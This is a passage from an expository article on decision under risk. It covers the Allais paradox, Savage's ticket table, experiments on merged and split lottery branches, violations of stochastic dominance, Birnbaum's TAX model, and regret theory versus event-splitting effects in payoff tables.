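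The table also specifies that a single ticket decides what both gambles would have paid, which the ordinary wording leaves open. Someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 learns that Gamble 3 would have paid $500,000. This is irrelevant under expected utility theory, but it might matter to a person who expects to feel regret, and experiments with payoff tables have tested that possibility. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests recasting the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about transitivity and about whether preferences should depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Savage needs the principle about probabilities to apply his conclusion about the table to the gambles as Allais worded them.

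### When other people see the branches split

Experimenters can split the branches without using the same numbered ticket for both lotteries. Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, compared the coalesced form with what they call the *canonical split form*. They rank each lottery's outcomes, then split the branches into the fewest that give both lotteries the same number of branches, with equal probabilities in matching positions. For the Allais choices, this gives branches of 1%, 10% and 89%, the same probabilities as the columns of Savage's table.

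They gave 54 students in Kiel 176 choices each and paid each student for one choice picked at random. Every problem in a test appeared four times, which let them separate real violations from slips. To show how slips can look like violations, they imagine 100 people, 23 of whom take the risky option in the first problem and the safe option in the second, while 11 do the reverse. Under a standard test, this imbalance would be evidence against expected utility. Yet it could arise if 80 people truly preferred the risky option in both problems and 20 the safe one, with error rates of 10% in the first problem and 30% in the second. About 22 of the 80 would slip only on the second problem (80 × 0.9 × 0.3), and between one and two of the 20 would slip only on the first (20 × 0.1 × 0.7), so about 23 people in total would choose the risky option and then the safe one.

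When people answer the same problem twice, the chance that they choose the risky option and then the safe one is e(1 − e) whatever they truly prefer, where e is the error rate. Researchers can therefore estimate e from repeated answers without assuming that expected utility theory is true. Birnbaum and colleagues used this method to correct for errors and estimate how many people truly violated the theory. In the table below, the "usual" violation is to choose the risky option in the first problem and the safe one in the second, like choosing Gamble 4 and then Gamble 1.

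| Change from the first problem to the second | Coalesced: usual | Coalesced: opposite | Split: usual | Split: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 89% chance goes from €0 to €16 (Allais's percentages) | 10% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Shared 40% chance goes from €0 to €44 | 30% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Shared 80% chance goes from €0 to €19 | 16% | 21% | 0% | 24% |
| Shared 10% chance goes from €21 to €42 | 29% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
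| Chances of winning go from 2% and 1% to 100% and 50% | 64% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Chances of winning go from 20% and 14% to 60% and 42% | 20% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Random error therefore doesn't explain the Allais pattern, and the way the branches are listed explains much of it. The version with Allais's own percentages is the least informative, because 88% of the students truly preferred the risky option in both coalesced problems, which left few violations for splitting to remove. One violation remained at 46% after splitting, so expected utility fails in the split form too. The gap between the coalesced and split columns is also evidence against cumulative prospect theory. Birnbaum and colleagues compared the two forms of the same lottery pair directly and found a significant difference in 9 of 14 pairs. In one pair, an estimated 28% truly preferred a 10% chance of €44 to a 20% chance of €19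 in coalesced form but had the opposite preference in split form, and nobody changed in the other direction.

In *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, Leland, Schneider and Wilcox found a similar shift among 137 American students. Their "transparent" layout has columns like Savage's, but the students drew from a separate bag of tickets for each lottery, so prizes in the same column did not depend on the same ticket. With merged branches, the share of students choosing the risky option in one of four sets of Allais choices rose from 43% in the counterpart of Situation 1 to 61% in the counterpart of Situation 2. In the transparent layout, it fell from 41% to 22%. The usual Allais pattern appeared in all four sets with merged branches and in none with the transparent layout. Three of the sets instead showed a significant pattern in the opposite direction in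 the transparent layout, which no theory known to Leland and colleagues predicts.

### Taking the common ratio effect apart

The last two rows of the table above test a relative of the Allais choices, the *common ratio effect*, in which an experimenter multiplies all the chances of winning by the same number and people switch options. Expected utility rules this out. Schmidt and Seidl point out that three weaker assumptions together rule it out too, so at least one of them must fail whenever the effect occurs:

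- *Compound independence*: a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each becomes the second stage of a two-stage lottery with the same first stage.
- *Reduction*: people treat a two-stage lottery like the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, before any branches are merged.
- *Coalescing*: merging branches with equal outcomes makes no difference.

To find out which one fails, they gave 162 Kiel undergraduates one choice each, for real money, in one of four versions.

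| Choice | Took the €3 option |
|---|---|
| €3 for certain, or an 80% chance of €4 | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Two stages: a 75% chance of nothing, otherwise the lottery chosen from the row above | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| One stage, split: 25% chance of €3; or 20% chance of €4, 5% of nothing, 75% of nothing | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| One stage, merged: 25% chance of €3; or 20% chance of €4, 80% of nothing | 11 of 41 (27%) |

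Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above. Adding a first stage tests compound independence, replacing two stages with one tests reduction, and merging the two "nothing" branches tests coalescing. Only merging had a noticeable effect. Schmidt and Seidl conclude that coalescing fails and the other two assumptions hold.

The groups were small for such a firm conclusion. The fall from 45% to 27% is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.087). With about 40 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 22 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate failure of compound independence or reduction.

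Earlier results on compound independence conflict. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked the same questions with imaginary prizes a thousand times larger, in Israeli pounds. They found that 80% took the sure prize in the one-stage problem and 78% took its counterpart in the two-stage problem, which agrees with the Kiel result. But according to Schmidt and Seidl, Cubitt and colleagues found in 1998 that the share fell from 62% to 34% when they added the first stage. Schmidt and Seidl say they cannot explain the difference.

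### Which answer counts

Savage thought the table had shown him what he really preferred. Many later writers have taken a similar view of inconsistent choices in general. Dietrich and colleagues quote Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 remark that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them, and the economist Itzhak Gilboa's view that behaviour is rational for a person who doesn't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein likewise appeal to errors that people would recognise as their own when they argue for "nudges", which are small changes in how choices are presented. Some experimental evidence fits this view. In all twelve comparisons by Leland and colleagues, more students chose consistently with expected utility in the transparent layout than in the merged one, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

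Dietrich and colleagues find Savage's reasoning coherent but deny that it identifies an error in this sense. With the ordinary wording of Situation 2, people compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference feels tiny. With the table, they compare 1% with zero, and the difference feels large. The radio example works the same way, since $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car but large next to nothing. Savage doesn't explain in either case why one comparison is right and the other wrong. His preference for $500,000 over ten chances in eleven of a larger prize was also an immediate reaction, to a different layout. He reasoned from that reaction to tickets 1 to 11 to a choice about the whole gamble, so his conclusion is no more secure than the reaction it rests on.

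The experiments give a further reason to doubt that the split form simply reveals a preference people already had. Across the twelve comparisons, the risky option was on average 30.9 percentage points less popular in the split form. If splitting only removed confusion, choices should have been consistent, perhaps with some random error, but three of the four Allais sets showed a systematic violation in the opposite direction. Schmidt and Seidl suggest that people give a bad outcome more weight when it is listed twice. Their split form added a second "nothing" to the €4 option only, so it may have made that option look worse instead of making the choice clearer.

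Birnbaum and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that a lottery's canonical split form depends on which lottery it is compared with. An 11% chance of $500,000 splits into 10% and 1% when compared with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, but would split into 6% and 5% when compared with a 6% chance. If splitting affects how much people value a lottery, they will value the same lottery differently in different comparisons, and their preferences may not be transitive.

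The common answers, Gambles 1 and 4, also don't cost anyone money for certain, unlike the popular pair of choices in the problem with the $240 gain and the $750 loss. If one ticket decided both situations, Gambles 1 and 4 together would pay $3,000,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on every other ticket, and so would Gambles 2 and 3.

A defender of the common answers can also object that the table leaves something out. Getting nothing from Gamble 2 means having turned down a certain fortune, whereas getting nothing from Gamble 4 is what the player expected. If that difference matters to the player, the two zeros are different outcomes and the choices don't violate expected utility. Savage accepts some such reinterpretations, for example that a pilot who risks his life on a stunt may do so to gain a reputation for courage. But he warns that reinterpreting outcomes too freely makes the theory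 impossible to contradict. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and he holds that other arguments are sometimes more convincing.

Experiments have tested whether people accept Savage's argument once they have heard it. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked students to make the Allais choices, then gave them an argument against the position they had taken and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom still did so the second time. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found people much more willing to revise. They first asked people which of several rules, including independence, they wanted their decisions to follow, with money depending on the answer. The same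 people then chose between lotteries, and whenever a choice conflicted with a rule they had picked, they could reconsider both. Many changed the choice to fit the rule.

The pressure on Slovic and Tversky's students to change their answers came from reading someone else's argument, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were shown that their answers conflicted with a rule they had adopted themselves. Pointing out the conflict may have hinted that they should remove it, though they were free to give up the rule instead. By Gilboa's definition, the common answers would be irrational only for people who revise them. Savage himself wrote that anyone who keeps such a pair of preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle.

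## Dominated lotteries that people choose when outcomes are merged

Merging branches changes how people answer Allais's questions and can also lead them to choose a dominated lottery. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1986 with lotteries in which the colour of a marble drawn at random from a box determines how much the player wins or loses.

| Form | Lottery | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
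|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| | B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| Coalesced | C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | none | 3%: lose $15 |
| | D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | none | 2%: lose $15 |

C is A with its two $15 losses merged, and D is B with its two $45 wins merged. B is $15 better than A on a green marble, $5 better on a blue one and the same on every other colour, so B dominates A, and D dominates C. All 88 people who chose between A and B chose B. Of the 124 who chose between C and D, 58% chose C, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real money. Most of them also gave C a higher cash value than D.

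Tversky and Kahneman explain the choice of C partly by the merging of outcomes, which hides the fact that D dominates C. In the merged form, a green marble wins $30 in C but loses $10 in D, and C has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has the reverse. Their other explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight. On the curves used for the coin game, a separate 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055, whereas raising a chance from 6% to 7% adds about 0.012. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the 1979 version of prospect theory scores C at about 2.8 and D at about 1.5.

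The result is weak evidence that most people prefer a dominated lottery. Birnbaum points out that 58% of 124 people is not significantly more than half, so the coalesced form may only have confused some people into choosing at random. The two forms also differ in how many branches they list, whether each colour has the same number of marbles in both boxes, and how many colours win or lose.

### Birnbaum's recipe

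In 1997 Birnbaum published a method for constructing pairs of lotteries in which he expected a clear majority of people to choose the dominated one. The method starts from a simple "root" lottery, such as a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.

- To make a worse lottery, split the $96 branch into 85% and 5%, and lower the prize on the 5% branch to $90. The result is G− = ($96, 0.85; $90, 0.05; $12, 0.10).
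- To make a better lottery, split the $12 branch into two branches of 5%, and raise the prize on one of them to $14. The result is G+ = ($96, 0.90; $14, 0.05; $12, 0.05).

G+ dominates the root, which dominates G−. The chance of winning at least a given amount changes only at the prize amounts, so comparing the two gambles at those four amounts is enough to check that G+ dominates G−.

| Amount | Chance of at least this much in G+ | Chance of at least this much in G− |
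|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

G+ is never behind, and it is ahead at $14 and at $96. Its expected value is $87.70, against $87.30 for G−.

Birnbaum and Navarrete gave this pair and three like it to 100 undergraduates, and 73 of them chose G−. Across the four pairs, 70% of choices went to the dominated lottery. In 12 other choices where the dominance was transparent, the same students chose the dominated lottery only 4% of the time. The students also stated how much they would pay to get their preferred lottery instead of the other one. Counting offers for G+ as negative, the average was $9.40 in favour of G−.

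Splitting a second time makes the dominance easy to see. In canonical split form, the two lotteries have the same probabilities line by line:

| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+, split | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| G−, split | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

The correct choice in the split form follows from *outcome monotonicity* alone, the assumption that raising a prize and changing nothing else makes a lottery better. In the coalesced form, it also depends on coalescing and transitivity. By monotonicity, G+ is better than the root with its $12 branch split in two. By coalescing, that version is exactly as good as the root itself, and as good as the root with its $96 branch split instead. By monotonicity again, this last version is better than G−, so by transitivity, G+ is better than G−. Anyone with a settled preference for G− must therefore violate at least one of these three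 assumptions. If the same person chooses correctly in the split form, coalescing is the most likely to have failed.

### Why weighting by rank rules out G−

Cumulative prospect theory first ranks the prizes from best to worst. For prizes x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, all of them gains, the value of a lottery is

V = v(x₁)W(P₁) + v(x₂)[W(P₂) − W(P₁)] + … + v(xₙ)[W(Pₙ) − W(Pₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the chance of winning at least xᵢ, and W is a weighting function that rises from W(0) = 0 to W(1) = 1.

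If the first two branches have the same prize x, their terms add up to v(x)W(P₁) + v(x)[W(P₂) − W(P₁)] = v(x)W(P₂). This is the term for a single merged branch, so the theory implies coalescing for any W and v.

For dominance, it helps to group the terms by steps between prizes. With the four amounts in G+ and G−, the value of either lottery is

V = v(12) + W(chance of $14 or more) × [v(14) − v(12)] + W(chance of $90 or more) × [v(90) − v(14)] + W(chance of $96 or more) × [v(96) − v(90)].

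The chances are 95%, 90% and 90% for G+, and 90%, 90% and 85% for G−. Each bracket is positive and W increases with probability, so G+ must score higher whichever such curves are used. With Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curves, G+ scores 42.2 and G− scores 41.9, whether split or coalesced.

Weighting each branch separately, without any editing, leads to absurd choices, which is a large part of why many theorists preferred the cumulative version. For example, a lottery might have ten branches of 10% each, paying $90, $91 and so on up to $99. On the usual curve each branch has a weight of about 0.19, so the ten weights add up to almost 1.9 and the lottery scores far above a sure $100. Kahneman and Tversky had seen this problem in the 1970s. Birnbaum (2006), in *Evidence against prospect theories in gambles with positive, negative, and mixed consequences*, quotes Kahneman's recollection that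 he and Tversky imagined "an ambitious graduate student looking for flaws" in their theory. They added the editing rule that merges branches because the theory would otherwise assign a higher value to two separate 1% chances of $100 than to one 2% chance.

### The TAX model

Birnbaum's alternative is the *transfer of attention exchange* model, or TAX, in which every branch counts separately, even when two have the same prize. The value of a lottery is a weighted average of its prizes, and the weights come from four steps:

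1. Rank the n branches from the best prize to the worst.
2. Give each branch a starting weight t(p) = p^0.7, where p is its probability.
3. Let each branch pass a share 1/(n + 1) of its starting weight to every branch ranked below it.
4. Divide each branch's final weight by the total, multiply by the prize, and add up the results.

In the general model, the share transferred in the third step is δ/(n + 1), where δ is a parameter, and the utility function for money can be curved. Birnbaum usually sets δ to 1 and, for prizes below $150, uses the dollar amounts themselves as utilities. The model still predicts risk aversion, because attention shifts from better outcomes to worse ones. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the $100 branch loses a third of its weight to the other branch and ends up with a third of the total, so the lottery is worth about $33.

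With three branches, the share in the third step is a quarter. In G+, the $96 branch starts at 0.929 and loses a quarter of that to each of the two branches below it, leaving 0.464.

| Lottery | Branch | Starting weight | After transfers | Share of total | Share × prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 90%: $96 | 0.929 | 0.464 | 39.5% | 37.96 |
| | 5%: $14 | 0.123 | 0.324 | 27.6% | 3.87 |
| | 5%: $12 | 0.123 | 0.386 | 32.8% | 3.94 |
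| G− | 85%: $96 | 0.892 | 0.446 | 36.7% | 35.26 |
| | 5%: $90 | 0.123 | 0.315 | 25.9% | 23.35 |
| | 10%: $12 | 0.200 | 0.453 | 37.3% | 4.48 |

The model values G+ at about 45.8 and G− at about 63.1, so it predicts a preference for G−, the dominated lottery. The two small prizes in G+ together have about 60% of the weight, although their combined probability is only 10%. The two large prizes in G− together have about 63% of the weight.

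In the split form, each of the four branches passes a fifth of its weight to every branch below it. The probabilities now match, so the branches have the same shares of the weight in both lotteries, 28.3%, 20.0%, 23.9% and 27.8%. G+ pays $6 more on the second branch and $2 more on the third, which raises its value by 0.200 × 6 + 0.239 × 2, or about 1.7. The values are 53.1 for G+ and 51.4 for G−, so the preference reverses. TAX predicts a preference for the lottery with better prizes whenever the branches match in probability, because the weights are then the same for both lotteries.

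Applying the model to each step of the recipe shows how much of the effect comes from splitting. The model values the root lottery at 58.1. Splitting its $96 branch, without changing any prize, raises the value to 64.7, and then cutting the prize on the 5% branch to $90 lowers it only to 63.1. Splitting the root's $12 branch instead lowers the value to 45.2, and then raising one of the $12 prizes to $14 adds only 0.6. The model therefore ranks the root and the two final lotteries in the opposite order from dominance.

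Because TAX takes an average, no lottery can be worth more than its best prize under the model, so the ten-branch lottery is never worth more than a sure $100. The model also predicts few violations of dominance outside the recipe. When Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch lotteries, one lottery dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but TAX gave the dominated one a higher value in fewer than 2 pairs per 10,000. The recipe came from an earlier model of the same family, with parameters fitted to earlier experiments, and Birnbaum published the prediction before anyone had tested it.

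### Twelve displays of the same choices

In 2004, Birnbaum tested whether coalescing fails only because decimals and percentages are hard to add, by varying how the page showed the probabilities across 12 conditions. The 3,440 participants each made 20 choices, with a chance to play one of them for a prize of up to $110. Everyone saw two recipe pairs in both coalesced and split form. On average, people chose the dominated lottery 64.3% of the time in coalesced form and 12.2% of the time in split form. In every condition, they chose it in significantly more than half of the coalesced choices.

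Some of these displays made the dominance easy to find. Pie charts let people compare areas by eye. Another listed the prize on each of 20 tickets, with one line for each different prize. Crossing off the tickets that both lotteries shared would have left $96 and $14 in G+ against $90 and $12 in G−. Still, 61% chose G−.

A third display stated the probability of winning each amount "or more". These probabilities define stochastic dominance, and cumulative prospect theory uses them. The display produced the most violations, 83% compared with 62% in a control group, although Birnbaum had expected it to reduce them, if anything. One possible reason is that people read each line as an ordinary branch, so that G− seemed to offer a 90% chance of about $90 where G+ offered a 95% chance of about $14.

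The marble condition separated two of the explanations that were confounded in 1986. Birnbaum gave 157 undergraduates the pairs in both forms, with either matching or different marble colours on corresponding branches.

| | Coalesced | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours in both boxes | 74.6% chose the dominated lottery | 14.6% |
| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

Matching the colours in the two boxes made almost no difference. If people treated "green" in one box and "green" in the other as the same event, matching colours should have hidden the dominance in the coalesced form and revealed it in the split form.

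In 2006 Birnbaum tested three more ways of displaying the lotteries on 433 people, including tables with numbered tickets like Savage's. Between 72% and 84% chose the dominated lottery when branches were merged, and about 10% chose it when they were split. On the pair G+ and G−, 310 people chose G− when the branches were merged and G+ when they were split, while 12 did the opposite. When Birnbaum changed all the prizes to losses and tested another 200 people, more than 70% again chose the dominated lottery in merged form.

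Merging can also reverse preferences where neither lottery dominates the other. In one of the 2004 conditions, Birnbaum gave 342 people these two choices:

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery | Chose the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 80%: $110; 10%: $44; 10%: $40 | 80%: $110; 10%: $98; 10%: $10 | 74% |
| Second choice | 80%: $98; 20%: $40 | 90%: $98; 10%: $10 | 33% |

The second choice is made from the first by lowering the $110 prize to $98 in both lotteries, lowering the $44 prize to $40 in the safer one, and merging equal prizes. According to cumulative prospect theory, lowering the $110 prize doesn't change anyone's preference, lowering the $44 prize can only hurt the safer lottery, and merging has no effect. The theory therefore predicts that people who chose the riskier lottery the first time will choose it again, but many switched. In TAX, merging takes weight from the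 $98 prizes in the riskier lottery and from the $40 prizes in the safer one. TAX values the riskier lottery at 69.6 and the safer one at 65.0 in the first choice, and at 58.3 and 68.0 in the second.

### Is it the weights or the comparison?

Tversky and Kahneman offer another explanation of why splitting helps. When the branches match, people can compare the lotteries branch by branch, see that one is never worse and choose it without valuing either. They compare this to a well-known visual illusion in which the shorter of two lines looks longer. Drawing a box around the lines lets the viewer work out which is longer, despite how they look.

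Two results show that comparison can't be the whole explanation. Birnbaum found the same violations when people valued lotteries one at a time and so had nothing to compare line by line. The second result comes from the ticket display that put at most ten tickets on a line. It spread the many $96 tickets over two lines in each lottery but left the two lotteries with unequal lines, so the dominance was still hard to see. If each line counts as a branch, TAX predicts that the advantage of G− shrinks from 17.3 to 4.5, which should reduce the violations but not reverse the majority. Violations fell to 53%, the lowest rate among the coalesced displays.

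TAX is worse at predicting the strength of people's preferences. The values it gives the two lotteries differ by only 1.7 in the split form, a tenth of the gap in the coalesced form, yet people chose the dominant lottery in nearly 88% of split choices and the dominated one in 64% of coalesced choices. If choices depended only on the difference in value, the split form should produce the smaller majority. People probably notice the dominance when they see matching lines, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, and this makes them agree more than the weights alone would. TAX with its usual settings also failed to predict the majority choice in another of Birnbaum's pairs, where people took more risk than it predicts.

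The editing stage of the original prospect theory includes a search for dominance. If people detected dominance between the root and G+ but missed it between G+ and G−, some of them would have circular preferences. In 2016 Birnbaum and others looked for such circular preferences and found almost none. This is evidence against the idea that people detect dominance in only some of the coalesced pairs, but not against the idea that they notice it when the lines match.

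### Carelessness and short cuts

People have little reason to think hard about G+ and G−, because the expected values differ by 40 cents and only a few participants play for money in most of these experiments. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, report that people who chose correctly tended to take longer. They summarise earlier results in which about 70% of people with a high-school education, 60% with a bachelor's degree and 50% with a doctorate violated dominance. The rate was 42% among people with doctorates who had read something on decision making.

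Pure carelessness, however, would make choices random and put the rate at 50%, not 70%. It would also have produced more errors than the 4% seen in Birnbaum and Navarrete's transparent choices. If everyone in their experiment had chosen at random, about 6 students in 100 would have picked the dominated lottery in all four pairs, but 41 in 100 did. In the "or more" display, 71% of people violated dominance on both recipe pairs, and Birnbaum estimates that 92% would have done so if they had made no slips. Money also seems to matter little. He reports an experiment with Martin in which the rate was much the same with a 1-in-15 chance of playing for up to $220 as with no payment.

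A more plausible kind of inattention is a short cut in which people cross off the lines that look alike ($96 against $96 and $12 against $12) and compare what is left, $90 against $14. They would then choose G−, ignoring the small differences in probability. This would also explain why people choose better in the split form, where crossing off equal lines leaves only comparisons that favour G+. But people should use the short cut most when matching colours prompt them to pair up the branches, and matching colours made no difference in the marble condition.

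Birnbaum (2005), in *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, compared a heuristic account with four mathematical models in seven studies with 1,802 participants. The heuristic had done well in earlier studies, but it could not explain why the rate of violations varied systematically with the probabilities. Most people also chose the dominated lottery when the dominant one had the higher prize on two of the three branches, so they cannot simply have been counting the branches on which each lottery pays more. In lotteries with both gains and losses, most people chose the dominated lottery even when the dominant one had a higher chance of winning and a lower chance of losing. Of the five models, TAX predicted the results most accurately.

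The *priority heuristic* is a more formal short cut. A person compares the worst prizes, then their probabilities, then the best prizes, and stops at the first difference that is large enough. G+ and G− have the same worst prize and the same best prize, and the probabilities of the worst prize differ by only 5 percentage points, so none of these three comparisons favours G−. Birnbaum (2008) adds that the heuristic predicts indifference in some choices where at least 90% of people pick the dominant lottery.

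TAX has other rivals. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Koester modify salience theory, in which outcomes that stand out get extra weight, to accommodate the violations that the original version could not. Xia, Nobandegani and colleagues, in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of Violation of Stochastic Dominance*, try to explain the violations by how people use limited mental resources. TAX outperformed one heuristic and three other formulas, but this does not establish that people go through its four steps.

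### Teaching people to split the branches

If people choose G− because they don't see that the two forms are the same, teaching them to split branches should make them choose it less often. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum began arguing about this in 2010 and eventually tested it together. Some of them expected training to greatly reduce the violations.

In the first experiment, 1,072 online participants (after exclusions) chose between lotteries of 20 or 25 tickets. Before any training, 68% chose the dominated lottery in the coalesced pair, compared with 18% of a separate group who saw the split pair. The training was an animation that switched between the two forms, with lines appearing and fading to mark where a branch split or merged. People had to switch at least six times and compare the lotteries ticket by ticket. When they faced the same problem again, 55% still chose the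 dominated lottery. Of the people who had instead trained on a similar problem with different prizes, 63% chose it, compared with 71% on their first problem.

The second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several reasons why the training might have achieved so little.

| Group | Chose G− before | Chose G− after |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only a 20-second pause | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Training | 69.7% | 59.2% |
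| Training; also asked which lottery is likelier to give a better outcome | 77.2% | 61.3% |
| The same, with "indifferent" and "equally likely" as possible answers | 73.6% | 53.4% |
| Training before any choice | not asked | 55.5% |

The group that only waited did not improve, so practice does not explain the gain in the trained group. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also had people repeat their choices to correct for slips. They estimate that 63% of trained people truly preferred G−, compared with 72% of those who had only waited. People were not just sticking to their first answer either, since those who trained before choosing did only about 4 percentage points better than the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

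Few of the people choosing between G+ and G− were actually indifferent. When people could say that they had no preference, only 17 of 401 did so before training and 6 afterwards.

The extra question asked which lottery was more likely to give a better outcome, and was meant to identify people who knew that G− was worse but liked it anyway. Nearly everyone who chose G− also said that it was more likely to give a better outcome. With a separate draw for each lottery, G+ would pay more than G− 14% of the time and less 9% of the time. But people may not have understood that the question was about likelihood. On a practice pair where one lottery paid more on most tickets but less on average, about half of the group in the third row failed to pick that lottery as more likely to do better, and this rose to 61% after training. Some were probably giving their overall opinion of the lottery instead.

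The training may have been too weak. People who switched between the forms more often made fewer violations afterwards, and Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that requiring more switches might have helped. They also point out that more careful people may both switch more and choose better, in which case forcing everyone to switch more would achieve little.

The clearest evidence about coalescing came from a choice between two descriptions of the same lottery, where neither option dominated the other. The 401 people in the fourth row also chose between G+ in coalesced form and G+ with its top prize split over two lines. Before training, 214 preferred the split version, 55 preferred the coalesced one and 132 were indifferent. TAX predicts this preference because it values the split version at 53.1 and the coalesced one at 45.8. The training included an animation that turned one version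 into the other. Minutes later, 187 people were indifferent, but more than half still preferred one version.

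## Payoff tables: regret, salience or the number of columns

In the previous section each lottery had its own list of branches, usually with its own draw. A *payoff table* shows both options together and lets one draw decide both, as Savage's numbered tickets did. Each column is a state, each row is an option, and each cell gives what the option pays in that state. Suppose a computer draws one of a hundred tickets:

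| | Tickets 1 to 40 | Tickets 41 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £15 |

A is a 40% chance of £20, and B is a 60% chance of £15. An experimenter can change this table in two ways without changing either lottery. One is to cut a column into identical parts, for instance by listing tickets 41 to 60 and tickets 61 to 100 separately. The other is to move B's £15 to tickets 1 to 60, so that the two options often win together:

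| | Tickets 1 to 40 | Tickets 41 to 60 | Tickets 61 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £15 | £15 | £0 |

Splitting a column changes only the description, but moving the £15 changes which tickets win it. In the original table, someone who takes B and draws ticket 7 wins nothing and sees that A would have paid £20. In the new one, they win £15 and have missed only £5. As with Savage's tickets, this difference is irrelevant under expected utility theory but could matter to someone who expects to feel regret. For years, experiments seemed to show that it does matter, but many of them had also changed the number of columns.

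### Regret theory

David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory* in 1982. It assumes that people compare what they get with what the other option would have paid, and that they take this into account before choosing. Suppose A pays x in some state and B pays y. Choosing A then gives a satisfaction of u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y)), where R stands for regret when its argument is negative and for rejoicing when it is positive. Choosing B gives u(y) + R(u(y) − u(x)). If d stands for u(x) − u(y), the advantage of A in that state is

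Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

and the person chooses A if

p₁Q(d₁) + p₂Q(d₂) + … + pₙQ(dₙ) > 0.

If R is a straight line, so is Q, and the theory gives the same choices as expected utility. The theory's distinctive predictions come from assuming that Q grows more than in proportion to d, so that missing out on £20 is more than twice as bad as missing out on £10.

A simple example is Q(d) = d² for positive differences and −d² for negative ones, where each pound adds one unit of utility. In the original table, A scores 0.4 × 20² − 0.6 × 15² = 160 − 135 = +25, so the person chooses A. When the wins overlap, A scores 0.4 × 5² − 0.2 × 15² = 10 − 45 = −35, so the person chooses B. This is a *juxtaposition effect*, a change of choice that depends on which payoffs share a column.

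Splitting a column has no effect in the theory. If a column with probability p becomes two columns with probabilities p′ and p″, its term pQ(d) becomes p′Q(d) + p″Q(d), which is the same number. Listing tickets 41 to 60 and 61 to 100 separately in the original table gives 160 − 45 − 90, which is again +25.

### What Starmer and Sugden found in 1993

The original table has two columns, and the table with overlapping wins has three. B's £15 appears once in the original and twice in the new table, while A's £20 appears once in both. If people give more weight to payoffs they see more often, the change will favour B even if nobody feels regret. An *event-splitting effect* occurs when listing one event as several shifts choices towards the option that pays more in that event. Here it pushes people towards B, as regret does.

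Earlier experiments had this problem. *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects* (Starmer and Sugden, 1989) used real gains and losses to test whether juxtaposition could explain the common ratio effect. Starmer and Sugden later credited Stephen Davies with suggesting that their experiments might have been measuring event-splitting instead.

One more table is enough to separate the two effects:

| | Tickets 1 to 40 | Tickets 41 to 60 | Tickets 61 to 100 |
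|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £15 | £15 |

This table is the original with one column split in two. Each payoff appears in the same number of columns, and with the same probabilities, as in the table with overlapping wins. Any difference in choices between this table and the original is therefore an event-splitting effect, while any difference between this table and the one with overlapping wins is a juxtaposition effect.

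In *Testing for Juxtaposition and Event-Splitting Effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested for the two effects independently and concluded that event-splitting largely explained the earlier results. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), who follow the same principle in their own design, report in *Salience or event-splitting* that the remaining juxtaposition effects were much weaker and not statistically significant. This removes most of the evidence for a large effect of regret, though a small one is still possible.

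Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects*, repeated the comparison with both full and incomplete information about the risks, and confirmed the 1993 result. Regret theory also allows circular preferences. Suppose X pays £0, £10 and £20 in three equally likely columns, Y pays £10, £20 and £0, and Z pays £20, £0 and £10. Y pays £10 more than X in two columns and £20 less in the third. Under regret theory, one £20 difference counts for more than two £10 differences, so the person chooses X. For the same reason, the person chooses Y over Z and Z over X. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had observed circular choices of this kind, which supported regret theory, but Humphrey notes in a later discussion paper that event-splitting might explain them too.

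Humphrey's other studies examined when the effect occurs. According to *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026), those studies suggest that an aversion to zero outcomes contributes to the effect, and that the effect weakens as people learn about the probabilities or judge the same problems repeatedly.

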